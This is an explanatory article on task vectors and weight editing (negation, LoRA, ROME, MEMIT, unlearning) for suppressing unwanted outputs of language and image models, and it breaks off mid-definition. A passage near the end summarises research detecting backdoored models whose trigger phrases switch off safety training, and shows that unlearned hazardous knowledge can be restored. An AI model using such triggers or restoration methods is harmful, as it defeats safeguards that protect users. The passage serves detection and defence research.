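# Weight-space task vectors for suppressing unwanted outputs of generative models

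## What is a task vector, and what does subtracting one do?

A task vector is the difference between a neural network's weights before and after a round of extra training, calculated by subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and showed that adding a task vector to a model strengthens whatever the extra training taught, while subtracting the vector weakens it. Subtracting a task vector is called negation. It takes little computation, and developers can use it to make a text or image generator produce less of something they do not want, such as abusive language, a living artist's style or passages memorised from the training data.

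### Weights, training and generation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, and its weights are the numbers it uses in those calculations. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training sets their values by repeatedly running the network on an example, computing a loss (a number that measures how wrong the output was), and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the first stage, pre-training, developers train the network on a huge, general collection of text or images. Fine-tuning then starts from the pre-trained weights instead of random ones, and trains the network for a much shorter time on a small collection that serves one purpose. The weights stay fixed during generation, when somebody uses the finished model.

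A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Fine-tuning usually adjusts the model's weights to maximise the log-probability of each correct token given the ones before it, summed over the whole dataset (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). Fine-tuning a model on insults therefore makes it assign more probability to insulting continuations.

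Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In training, the network receives a picture mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise the network predicts, until a picture remains. The network also receives the user's text prompt at each step, which steers the result. Latent diffusion models save computation by working on a compressed code of the image, which a separate decoder then turns into pixels. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) edit the noise-predicting network of one such model, Stable Diffusion.

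### The arithmetic

Write all the weights of a model in a fixed order, as one long list, and call the list θ. If θ_pre is the list before fine-tuning and θ_ft the list after it, the task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

with the subtraction done entry by entry. An edited model has the weights

θ_new = θ + λτ

where λ is the edit strength. (Some papers, that of Pham and colleagues among them, write α.) The θ on the right is often the pre-trained model itself, though it can be another model with the same architecture. Starting from θ_pre, λ = 0 changes nothing and λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model exactly. Negation flips the sign: θ_new = θ − λτ.

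Suppose a network has only two weights, θ_pre = (0.50, −0.20) before fine-tuning and θ_ft = (0.80, −0.10) after. The task vector is the difference, τ = (0.30, 0.10). Subtracting half of it, (0.15, 0.05), from the pre-trained weights gives (0.35, −0.25).

The three points lie on a straight line, with the pre-trained model in the middle. Adding half of τ would have given (0.65, −0.15), which lies between the two trained models. Subtracting goes the other way, past the pre-trained model to (0.35, −0.25), which is why Ilharco and colleagues describe negation as extrapolation. No training run passed through that point while lowering a loss, so one has to test whether a model with those weights still writes fluent sentences.

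Task vectors can also be combined by addition and analogy. Addition sums the task vectors of several tasks to get one model that can do them all. For pairs of image-classification tasks, Ilharco and colleagues found that the combined model kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models on average. Analogy helps when data is scarce for one task but plentiful for related ones. For example, photographs of lions indoors are rare, so one takes the vector for lions outdoors and adds the difference between the vectors for dogs indoors and dogs outdoors. In general, if A is to B as C is to D, the vector for D is estimated as τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A).

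### LoRA: a small task vector

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so the task vector takes up as much storage as the model. For GPT-3 that means about 350 gigabytes per task. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed, and it has become a standard way to fine-tune large models. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns a change to it in the form of a product:

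W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small, often in single digits. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, which has about 151 million entries, a LoRA of rank 4 trains only 98,304 numbers. B starts as all zeros, so the model is identical to the original when training begins. With r = 4 and only some of the matrices changed, the saved file for GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

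The LoRA product BA is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, so it serves directly as a task vector. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the task vector τ as BA times a fixed scaling constant on the matrices that LoRA adapts, and zero everywhere else.

To negate an ordinary task vector, one flips the sign of every number in it. LoRA stores a weight change as the product of two matrices, B and A. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* that flipping the signs in both matrices has no effect, because (−B)(−A) = BA. Negating the change requires flipping only one matrix, and they flip B. The edit strength needs the same care, since halving both matrices would quarter their product.

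Negating a LoRA is different from removing one. Hu and colleagues note that a user who has merged BA into the weights can subtract it to recover W₀ before switching to another task. Negation subtracts BA from a model that never contained it, which moves the weights from W₀ to W₀ − BA, the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

### What the edit requires

Subtraction pairs each weight in one model with the weight at the same position in the other, so the two models must share an architecture. If fine-tuning adds new parts, such as an output layer for a classifier, those parts have no counterpart to subtract. Normally the models must also share their starting weights, because weights at the same position in networks that began from different random numbers don't necessarily correspond. In all their experiments, Ilharco and colleagues combine models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained checkpoint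 (a saved set of weights), and Zhang and colleagues treat a common checkpoint as a necessary condition.

The starting model can be one that has already been fine-tuned. To detoxify Alpaca-LoRA, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, Zhang and colleagues trained it further on toxic instruction-and-answer pairs and subtracted only the weight change from this second stage. If they had measured the change from the original pre-trained model, the vector would have included instruction-following too, and subtracting it would have weakened that ability along with the toxicity.

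Once the vector exists, the edit takes very little computation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* that it takes under a second on an ordinary processor for a robot-control model with about 1.4 billion weights. The edited model has the same size and shape as the original, so it needs no extra memory or computation to generate outputs. Trying a different λ requires new testing but no new training.

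### Why train the unwanted behaviour first?

To make a model less abusive, an editor first fine-tunes it on insults, because nobody can look through billions of pre-trained weights and pick out the ones behind the insults. Fine-tuning finds a direction in weight space that produces more of them. The task vector is that direction, and the editor subtracts it from the pre-trained weights to make insults less likely.

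A more obvious approach would be to train against the behaviour directly, by running the training procedure in reverse so that the loss on the unwanted data goes up. This is gradient ascent. Ilharco and colleagues compared the two on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. They tried to make it worse at eight tasks, among them reading digits and recognising traffic signs, while keeping its accuracy on ImageNet, a large general set of photographs. They also subtracted a random vector, scaled layer by layer to the size of the real one. For the largest model the average accuracies were these:

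| Model | Eight target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| After gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| After random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| After negation | 19.0% | 72.9% |

Gradient ascent ruined the model. The random vector reduced ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vector did but achieved very little, so the direction of the move matters far more than its size. The table somewhat understates how well gradient ascent can work, however. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues report that moving only part of the way towards the gradient-ascent model gave better trade-offs than negation did.

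The same appendix also reports that negation lowered accuracy most on the tasks where fine-tuning had raised it most. If a model already shows a behaviour strongly, further training on that behaviour changes little, and the resulting vector gives a poor direction to move away from. The method is therefore least effective for the models that most need it. The suggested alternative in such cases is a vector from gradient ascent.

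Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, object that every new trait requires fine-tuning a second checkpoint to express it, and they propose a substitute that needs no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also leaves the user with a model trained to produce the unwanted outputs, which they must store safely or delete.

### Why measure a control task?

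A low score on an unwanted behaviour, such as insulting people, means little on its own, because a model that outputs random characters would also score low. Researchers therefore also test the edited model on a control task, where the edit should leave performance unchanged. In the CLIP experiment, the control task was ImageNet. For language models, the usual control is perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, so lower is better.

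Researchers also use control tasks to choose λ. For CLIP, Ilharco and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest one that preserved at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. For the language model GPT-2, they kept the largest λ that left perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. At that setting, the share of GPT-2 Large's outputs that were toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) still uses the 95% rule to report negation results.

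When a paper reports that negation did little harm to the control task, that is largely because the selection rule limits the harm in advance. In the table above, control accuracy after negation is 72.9%, about 97% of the original 75.5% and close to the permitted floor. The informative result is how far target accuracy fell within that limit.

A single control task may also be too few to reveal the damage from an edit. Wang and colleagues tested negation on models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They took a model trained on ten skills and subtracted the vector for one skill at a time. At full strength, the edit failed to suppress three of the skills, and for two others it destroyed everything else along with the target. For the remaining five, with λ tuned for each skill, the target skill succeeded in 0 of 20 trials from starting positions that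 the researchers had not used for tuning. But the nine other skills kept, on average, only 52% of their original success rate, ranging from 78% after the least damaging edit to 4% after the most damaging. Each of the five edits also seriously harmed at least one skill with no evident connection to the target.

Robot control is a harsh test because one small error can spoil a whole sequence of movements, so the figures may not apply to text or images. The lesson about measurement still applies, because perplexity averages over a lot of ordinary text, and a model could lose a narrow ability without changing that average much.

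### The other "task vector"

Since 2023, "task vector" has also meant a set of activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes afresh for each input. This meaning comes from research on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", for example, a model continues with "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the activations at the final arrow in a middle layer and inserted them into a new run that contained a query but no examples. Across 18 simple tasks, the model kept roughly 80 to 90% of the accuracy it had with the examples present, against 10 to 20% with neither examples nor insertion.

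They called the copied activation a task vector too. In a footnote, they credit Ilharco and colleagues with the term and acknowledge giving it a second meaning. Later papers on in-context learning, including *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), have kept this usage. The second paper lists "function vectors" and "in-context vectors" as names for concurrent methods.

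The two kinds of task vector have little in common beyond the name. A task vector in the 2022 sense has one entry for every weight in the model, comes from a training run, and changes the model until someone undoes the edit. The in-context kind is a single internal state that comes from one pass over a prompt and has no effect once the run ends. Inserting it is closer to activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs and leaves the weights alone. Perin and colleagues, however, use activations to edit the weights without any training. They average a model's activations over responses that show a trait and over responses that do not, take the difference, and convert it into a permanent change to the weight matrices, which a user can add or subtract like any other task vector.

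## Which findings about weights led to this kind of edit?

Task arithmetic grew out of experiments on weight interpolation, in which researchers mixed the weights of two trained networks and found that the mixture still worked. Ilharco and colleagues name that research as their inspiration. Meanwhile, researchers in interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, were tracing facts to particular weight matrices and rewriting them there. Their edits also amount to adding a matrix to the weights, but the two methods rest on different evidence. Researchers who interpolate weights only check whether accuracy holds up, while those who edit a located fact rely on a theory of what one matrix does.

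### Mixing the weights of two networks

There is no obvious reason why a mixture should work. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the point halfway between two good settings could easily be useless. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested when it is and when it isn't. They stopped an image classifier at some point in its training, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same pictures. Only the random order of the pictures and the random alterations applied to them differed. Then they measured the error of the mixtures

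αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

at 30 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1.

The quantity of interest is the error barrier, which is the highest error anywhere on the line minus the average error of the two endpoints. If the two networks misclassify 8% and 10% of pictures and the worst mixture misclassifies 10.5%, the barrier is 1.5 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues treated anything below 2 points as no barrier, and called such a pair of networks linearly mode connected. (*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, from 2023, credits them with the term.)

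Copies that split before training, from identical random weights, usually could not be mixed. For every network except the smallest, a digit recogniser with 266,000 weights, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. This barrier shrank if the copies split later, and it disappeared early in training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one network needed 1.5% of training before the split and another needed 3%. Two larger networks trained on ImageNet needed 16% and 20%.

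When Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run after the split, the barriers were the same. So for these networks, the effect of splitting late doesn't come from the copies having less time to drift apart. On the training images, the overall result is slightly less consistent than on the test images, because one of the ImageNet networks had a barrier at every split point they tried.

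Two networks can therefore be mixed if they share the early part of their training. A pre-trained model is well past that part, which would explain why models fine-tuned from one checkpoint mix well and why task arithmetic normally requires a common starting point. Frankle and colleagues didn't study fine-tuning, so this explanation is an inference, but later experiments support it.

### From mixing to subtracting

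Mixing a pre-trained model with its fine-tuned version is the same as adding a fraction of the task vector:

(1 − α)θ_pre + αθ_ft = θ_pre + ατ

According to the literature that Ilharco and colleagues review, accuracy on the new task rises steadily as α goes from 0 to 1. Some of the same researchers used this in 2022 to "patch" CLIP. They fine-tuned it on a task it did badly, then moved its original weights only part of the way towards the fine-tuned ones, so that it improved on that task and kept its other abilities. Sometimes a patch also helped with a task it had no data for. For instance, moving towards a model fine-tuned on handwritten digits improved the reading of house numbers in photographs.

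Model soups, another idea from 2022, average several models that researchers have fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. With n of them, the average is

(1/n)(θ₁ + … + θₙ) = θ_pre + (1/n)(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

so a soup is the pre-trained model plus the average of the task vectors. Such averages can keep or even improve the accuracy of the separate models. Fine-tuning has to be gentle, though. The soup experiments found that a larger learning rate (the size of each training step) made accuracy fall along the line between two fine-tuned models. Ilharco and colleagues saw the same when they added task vectors: as the learning rate went up, the combined model got worse faster than the separate ones did.

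All of these mixtures lie between trained models. Negation moves the weights from the pre-trained model in the direction opposite to fine-tuning, which the interpolation experiments had not tested. Their results made subtraction worth trying, but the evidence that it works comes from tests of negation.

Ilharco and colleagues also computed task vectors from checkpoints saved during fine-tuning and found that these soon pointed in nearly the same direction as the final one. When they added the early vectors for two image tasks to the pre-trained model, accuracy levelled off after a few hundred training steps. The direction of the weight change seems to be set early in fine-tuning, which makes the straight line look less arbitrary. These results don't explain why moving along the line should change one behaviour and spare others, a property called weight disentanglement.

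### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Interpretability researchers began with the parts of the network. A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, consists of layers, and each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part takes the vector for one token and computes something to add to it. In 2021, Geva, Schuster and colleagues showed that this second part can be read as a memory. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Vector Weakening*, write it as

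FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V = c₁(x)v₁ + c₂(x)v₂ + … + cₘ(x)vₘ

Here x is the token's vector, and K and V are weight matrices with m rows each. The layer compares x with every row of K to get m scores, which the function f turns into coefficients c₁ to cₘ. The output is the sum of the rows of V, each multiplied by its coefficient. A row of K acts as a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of V is the value the layer adds when that pattern is present.

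If one key responded to text about the Space Needle, and its value raised the probability of "Seattle", changing that value would be enough to change the model's output about the Space Needle. In real layers, many keys respond to any given token. But if this simplified account is roughly right, an editor can change a small part of the network without first training the model on the unwanted output.

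### Rewriting one memory

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022, edits a model's weights to change a single fact. For example, it can make the model complete "The Space Needle is located in" with a city other than Seattle.

Researchers looked for the right layer with causal tracing. *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* (Das, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as three runs of the model. The first run is normal, and the researcher saves all the activations. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the important words, such as "Space Needle", which makes the right answer, "Seattle", less likely. The third run has the same noise, but the researcher restores one saved activation from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information the answer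 depends on. Repeating this for every layer and word, over many prompts, shows where the recovery is strongest.

The edit then changes one matrix W in the chosen layer. This is the second feed-forward matrix, V in the formula above, transposed so that it multiplies a column of coefficients. "Key" now means something slightly different: the whole column of coefficients that goes into W. Call the key for the Space Needle k*, and call the output that would make the model name the new city v*. (An optimisation finds v*.) The new matrix W′ has to satisfy

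W′k* = v*

Infinitely many matrices W′ satisfy W′k* = v*, and ROME uses the one that least disturbs what W already stores. The columns of K₀ are the existing keys, and the columns of V₀ are their values. ROME assumes that W is the least-squares fit from K₀ to V₀, so WC = V₀K₀ᵀ, where C = K₀K₀ᵀ. It then minimises the squared error ‖W′K₀ − V₀‖² subject to W′k* = v*.

A constraint like this calls for Lagrange multipliers, one for each entry of v*. Collect them in a column Λ. Setting the derivative to zero, with a factor of 2 absorbed into Λ, gives

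W′C − V₀K₀ᵀ = Λk*ᵀ

Replace V₀K₀ᵀ by WC, then multiply on the right by C⁻¹. Because C is symmetric, the result is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Applying both sides to k* and using the constraint gives v* = Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. The product (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number, so

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the gap between the output we want and the output W gives now.

Take the smallest possible case, with C and W both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Before the edit, Wk* = (1, 0). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). The change to the matrix is Λ times the row (1, 0), and the new matrix has the rows

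W′ = [0, 0; 1, 1]

After the edit, the input (1, 0) gives (0, 1), as required, and the input (0, 1) still gives (0, 1).

In general, an input x keeps its old output only when (C⁻¹k*)ᵀx = 0. In the example, the two inputs are independent because C is the identity matrix. If the existing keys overlap, so that C has the rows [2, 1; 1, 2], the same calculation gives W′ = [0, 0.5; 1, 0.5]. The input (0, 1) then produces (0.5, 0.5), and only inputs along the direction (1, 2) keep their old outputs. With thousands of overlapping keys, some side effects are hard to avoid.

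ROME changes a weight matrix by adding a column times a row. This has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA, so it could be stored and subtracted like any other LoRA. But ROME calculates the change for one matrix and from one intended answer. That works better for changing a fact about a building than for removing a tendency to be abusive, which has no single wrong answer to replace.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

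*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested ROME's argument that a fact should be edited where it is located. It found that the place where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict the best place to edit it. Edits can work well in layers that the tracing does not identify.

The two findings are compatible. Causal tracing identifies which activations restore an answer after damage, whereas an edit only has to put the new answer where later layers will use it. Since each layer adds its output to a running total, there may be many such places. It therefore makes sense to try several layers, perhaps starting with those that causal tracing highlights, and measure the results, as when choosing λ.

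Das and colleagues encountered the same problem with toxic text. They selected about 1,300 prompts that looked harmless but led GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, to toxic continuations. For each prompt, they used the phrase that an automatic classifier rated most toxic as the key and the first token of the toxic continuation as the value. For most prompts, causal tracing pointed to the feed-forward parts of the first six layers.

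They then edited the model with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes many memories at once. Its update for a layer is

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where K now holds the new keys, C again describes the old ones, and R holds the gaps between wanted and current outputs. MEMIT balances new memories against old ones, where ROME insists on the new one exactly. In the 2 × 2 example, it would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

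The new value was either the first word of a harmless continuation or a canned refusal. These are the results for the refusal, with perplexity measured on the prompts themselves:

| Layers edited | Toxic generations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.86% | 78.2 |
| One, chosen at random (average of five) | 47.53% | 88.1 |
| One, chosen by causal tracing | 56.24% | 88.6 |
| Several, chosen at random | 28.61% | 106.1 |
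| Several, chosen by causal tracing | 53.42% | 105.6 |

The largest drop, the one reported in the paper's abstract, came from editing layers chosen at random. Das and colleagues argue that editing the traced layers nevertheless preserves text quality better. Perplexity gives little support for this when the new value is a refusal, because random and traced layers score almost the same. It gives more support when the new value is a harmless word. In that case, editing several random layers raised perplexity to 129, compared with 98.9 for several traced layers.

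The best evidence for editing traced layers rather than random ones is the quality of the generated text. On a subset of about 100 prompts, GPT-3.5 graded the output at 2.73 when several random layers were edited and 3.29 when traced layers were. In one sample from a model with random edits, the text keeps repeating "provocative prompts", a phrase from the canned refusal. Some of the drop in toxicity may simply come from the model producing incoherent text.

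Das and colleagues also tried deleting the memories. Instead of inserting a new answer, they made the toxic token less likely, much as gradient ascent does, and penalized changes to the model's output on a standard set of other prompts. On the smaller set of prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22.25% of the output toxic, compared with 31.27% for editing in the same layers. Deletion also had better perplexity (102.4 against 105.6) and coherence (3.82 against 3.29). Deletion in randomly chosen early layers reduced toxicity to 19.41% but raised perplexity to 125.9.

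Causal tracing helped somewhat in deciding where to delete, but much less in deciding where to edit. The evidence is thin because it comes from one old model, and Das and colleagues did not test whether the changes carry over to prompts outside the edited set.

### Reading the weights directly

Causal tracing needs prompts that bring out the behaviour. Some researchers try to read the weights themselves.

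Parameter decomposition, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The method uses optimisation to find simple components of the weights, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. Ideally, each would do one job. If one produced insults, an editor could subtract it without first training a model to insult people. The early experiments used toy networks, where the researchers already knew the correct components. A second version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), was designed to handle somewhat larger networks, but it is still far from being able to find a tendency to insult people in a full language model.

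The difference between two sets of weights is easier to read than the weights as a whole. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the task vector between a base language model and its fine-tuned version. For each matrix they study, they split the difference ΔW by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a column vector times a row vector, like ROME's edit, and the terms are ordered by size. The vector uᵢ is the direction in which term i shifts the matrix's output. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer and claim that these correspond to what the model learned in fine-tuning.

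In the test, researchers measured how closely a model's activations aligned with each direction during ordinary conversations and recorded the highest and lowest values. They flagged any later input that fell outside this range. False alarms become rarer as conversations accumulate. The nth conversation has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model, t is 1,280, so the bound after a million conversations is roughly 0.26%.

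Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on models with backdoors, secret trigger phrases that switch off a model's safety training. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts with a trigger, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which they attribute to trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were also common in the ordinary conversations.

The method also worked on models that developers had trained to forget something. It flagged 91% of responses to questions about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of responses to harmful requests from a model trained to block them. For a third model, which was supposed to have lost hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, the figure was only 36%. Yet cancelling some of these directions in that model's activations brought back 77% of the original score on the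 biology questions, which shows that the fine-tuning had left much of the knowledge in place.

Subtracting the base model's weights matters because it removes most of what pre-training put there. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. But the directions found in the difference also reflect everything else that fine-tuning taught. In publicly released chat models, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions for refusals, mathematics and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Negating a whole task vector pushes against all of these other skills and behaviors at once.

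### Turning down selected values

Knowledge Vector Weakening, which Kim and colleagues published in January 2026, returns to the key-value view and needs neither fine-tuning nor gradients. It is for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It aims to make a model forget some data (the forget set, here data about certain people) while remembering other data (the retain set).

The method runs the model on both sets and records the average coefficient of every value vector in the feed-forward layers, counting only the tokens of the answer. Call the two averages c_f and c_r. A vector with a larger average on the forget set gets weaker, and the others stay as they are. Kim and colleagues define the multiplier through a logarithm and an exponential, but for the vectors that change it simplifies to

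(c_r / c_f)^γ

where γ sets the strength. They tested values of γ up to 0.05. At 0.05, a vector with ten times the average coefficient on the forget set keeps 89% of its length after one step. The method repeats the step as it works through the forget set, and if the ratio stayed the same, 20 steps would leave 10%.

CLEAR is a benchmark of 200 invented people with pictures. Kim and colleagues edited a model with about 2 billion weights to make it forget 5% of these people. Its accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 41% to 0%, while its accuracy on the rest rose from 43% to 48%. The five training-based methods they compared reduced that first accuracy only to between 6% and 29%. After the edit, the model described one man's long white beard and the award in his hands, whereas after several of the other methods it gave him a wrong name.

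The second benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, was harder. Its score measures how much the model's answers overlap with the reference answers, and the target is the score of a model that was never trained on the people to be forgotten. When 5% of the people were to be forgotten, Knowledge Vector Weakening lowered the score from 0.650 to 0.561, close to the target of 0.556. At 15%, it lowered the score from 0.609 to 0.575, which was still above the target of 0.502.

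The method depends on comparing the forget set with the retain set. When Kim and colleagues removed the retain set in an ablation, accuracy on the forgotten people still fell to 0%, but so did accuracy on the invented people the model should have remembered. Scores on real faces and general questions hardly changed. The vectors that respond to one invented person evidently respond to the others too, and the forget set alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

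This is a more encouraging result for locating before editing than the one from GPT-2-XL, but causal tracing picked out whole layers, while Knowledge Vector Weakening scores each value vector and uses the score to set how much to change it. The method treats the vectors separately, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for how they work together. They mention task arithmetic as related work but did not include negation in their comparison, so their results don't show which of the two methods causes more forgetting for the same damage.

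## Why should a straight line in weight space change one behaviour and spare others?

Unlike Knowledge Vector Weakening, which accounts for the data the model should keep, negation derives its task vector from the unwanted data alone. Yet the edit changes weights that the model also uses for everything else. If its other abilities survive, the geometry of the weights must explain why.

### A small step

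Pick one number that the network computes, such as the score it gives to an insulting word as the next token. Call it f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of weights. The gradient ∇f(x; θ) is a list of the same length, and each entry gives the rate at which the output rises when that weight rises. For a small enough edit, the contributions of the separate weights simply add up:

f(x; θ + λτ) ≈ f(x; θ) + λ∇f(x; θ)·τ

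The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. Subtracting the task vector only flips the sign, so the output changes by −λ∇f·τ.

The vector τ is the same for every input, but the gradient varies. An edit can therefore lower the output on one input and leave it unchanged on another if the second input's gradient is orthogonal to τ, so that their dot product is zero.

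Suppose a model has two weights and its output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The gradient is then just the input itself, (x₁, x₂). Subtracting τ = (0.3, 0) at full strength has these effects:

| Input | ∇f·τ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Target (1, 0) | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Control (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Control (0.6, 0.8) | 0.18 | −0.18 |

The last input overlaps with the target and receives 60% of the intended effect. A smaller λ doesn't help, because it shrinks the changes to this input and to the target by the same proportion.

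The more weights a network has, the closer two random directions are to perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.0001 for 100 million weights. A random step should therefore have very little effect. When Ilharco and colleagues added a random vector as long as the task vector to GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic outputs stayed at 4.8% and perplexity at 16.4. On CLIP, a random vector lowered accuracy by a few points, so the formula must leave something out. But the gradients of real inputs are not random, because inputs that rely on the same parts of the network have similar gradients. An insult and a polite sentence both need grammar, so their gradients should be partly similar.

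### What fine-tuning puts into the vector

One step of gradient descent on a whole training set changes the weights by −η∇L, where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. After that step,

τ = −η∇L(θ_pre)

exactly. This is the starting point of Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. Later steps use gradients from slightly different weights, so the equation becomes approximate. They prove that adding up the vectors of several tasks still gives almost the same weights as training on all the tasks together, with an error of order η² that depends on the curvature of the loss.

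The proof assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset, whereas practitioners use small batches and more elaborate optimisers. But in image classification experiments, the gradients of the first five epochs (passes through the data) had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those of the first epoch. Models that Zhou and colleagues merged after a single epoch did about as well as fully trained ones. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the same account and adds that each layer's part of a task vector is close to low-rank, which would help explain why a LoRA can hold it.

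Zhou and colleagues were interested in merging, but their equation can be applied to negation too. By the chain rule, ∇L is a weighted sum of the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) at the training examples xᵢ. Putting that into the small-step formula gives, for any input x,

change in f(x) ≈ −λ[β₁k(x₁, x) + … + βₙk(xₙ, x)], with k(xᵢ, x) = ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(x)

Here βᵢ reflects how strongly fine-tuning pushed the output on example i, and k is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on another. In the two-weight model, k is the dot product of the two inputs. If fine-tuning used the single example (1, 0) with β = 0.3, the control input (0.6, 0.8) has a kernel value of 0.6, so its output falls by 0.18, as before. To first order, then, negation spares exactly those inputs whose outputs would not change under training on the unwanted data.

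Subtracting a one-step task vector is identical to taking a step of gradient ascent, since θ − λτ = θ + λη∇L. Yet gradient ascent ruined CLIP, while negation did not. The difference probably arises after the first step. Gradient ascent keeps recomputing the gradient as the loss rises, and because the loss has no upper limit, this can continue indefinitely. Fine-tuning lowers the loss, and gradients shrink as the model learns, so the resulting vector has a limited length. This would fit Ilharco and colleagues' finding that moving only part of the way towards the gradient-ascent model gave better trade-offs.

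### Subtraction is not addition in reverse

According to the small-step formula, if adding τ raises an output by some amount, subtracting τ lowers it by the same amount. Real networks curve, and a better approximation to the change along the line is

aλ + ½bλ²

where a is the slope at the starting point, b is the curvature, and a negative λ means subtraction. With a slope of 0.3 and a curvature of 0.4, the changes are:

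| λ | Change in output |
|---|---|
| +1 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.1 |
| −0.75 | −0.1125 |
| −1 | −0.1 |
| −1.5 | 0 |

Adding the full task vector changes the output by +0.5, but subtracting it changes the output by only −0.1. Subtracting half the vector has the same effect as subtracting all of it, and subtracting one and a half times the vector returns the output to its original value. If the curvature were −0.4 instead of 0.4, subtraction would have a larger effect than addition. An editor therefore can't judge a negated model by how well the fine-tuned one performs.

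Fine-tuning and negation change accuracy by different amounts, and which change is larger depends on the model. With ViT-B/32, the smallest of three versions of CLIP, fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the eight target tasks by 41.9 points, while negation lowered it by 24.3. With the largest, ViT-L/14, fine-tuning raised it by 29.2 points and negation lowered it by 45.8. These differences can't be attributed to curvature alone, because Ilharco and colleagues tuned λ for the subtraction and because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

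A corollary about "negated" networks in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) does not apply to negation in the sense used here. It states that a negated network has a larger expected error than the fine-tuned one, but there negation means subtracting τ from the fine-tuned weights, which only restores the pre-trained model, as removing a LoRA does.

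### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined the property that would make an edit harmless, without assuming small steps. Give each task t its own set of inputs D_t, with no overlap between the sets. A network has weight disentanglement for the task vectors τ₁ to τ_T if, over some range of strengths α₁ to α_T,

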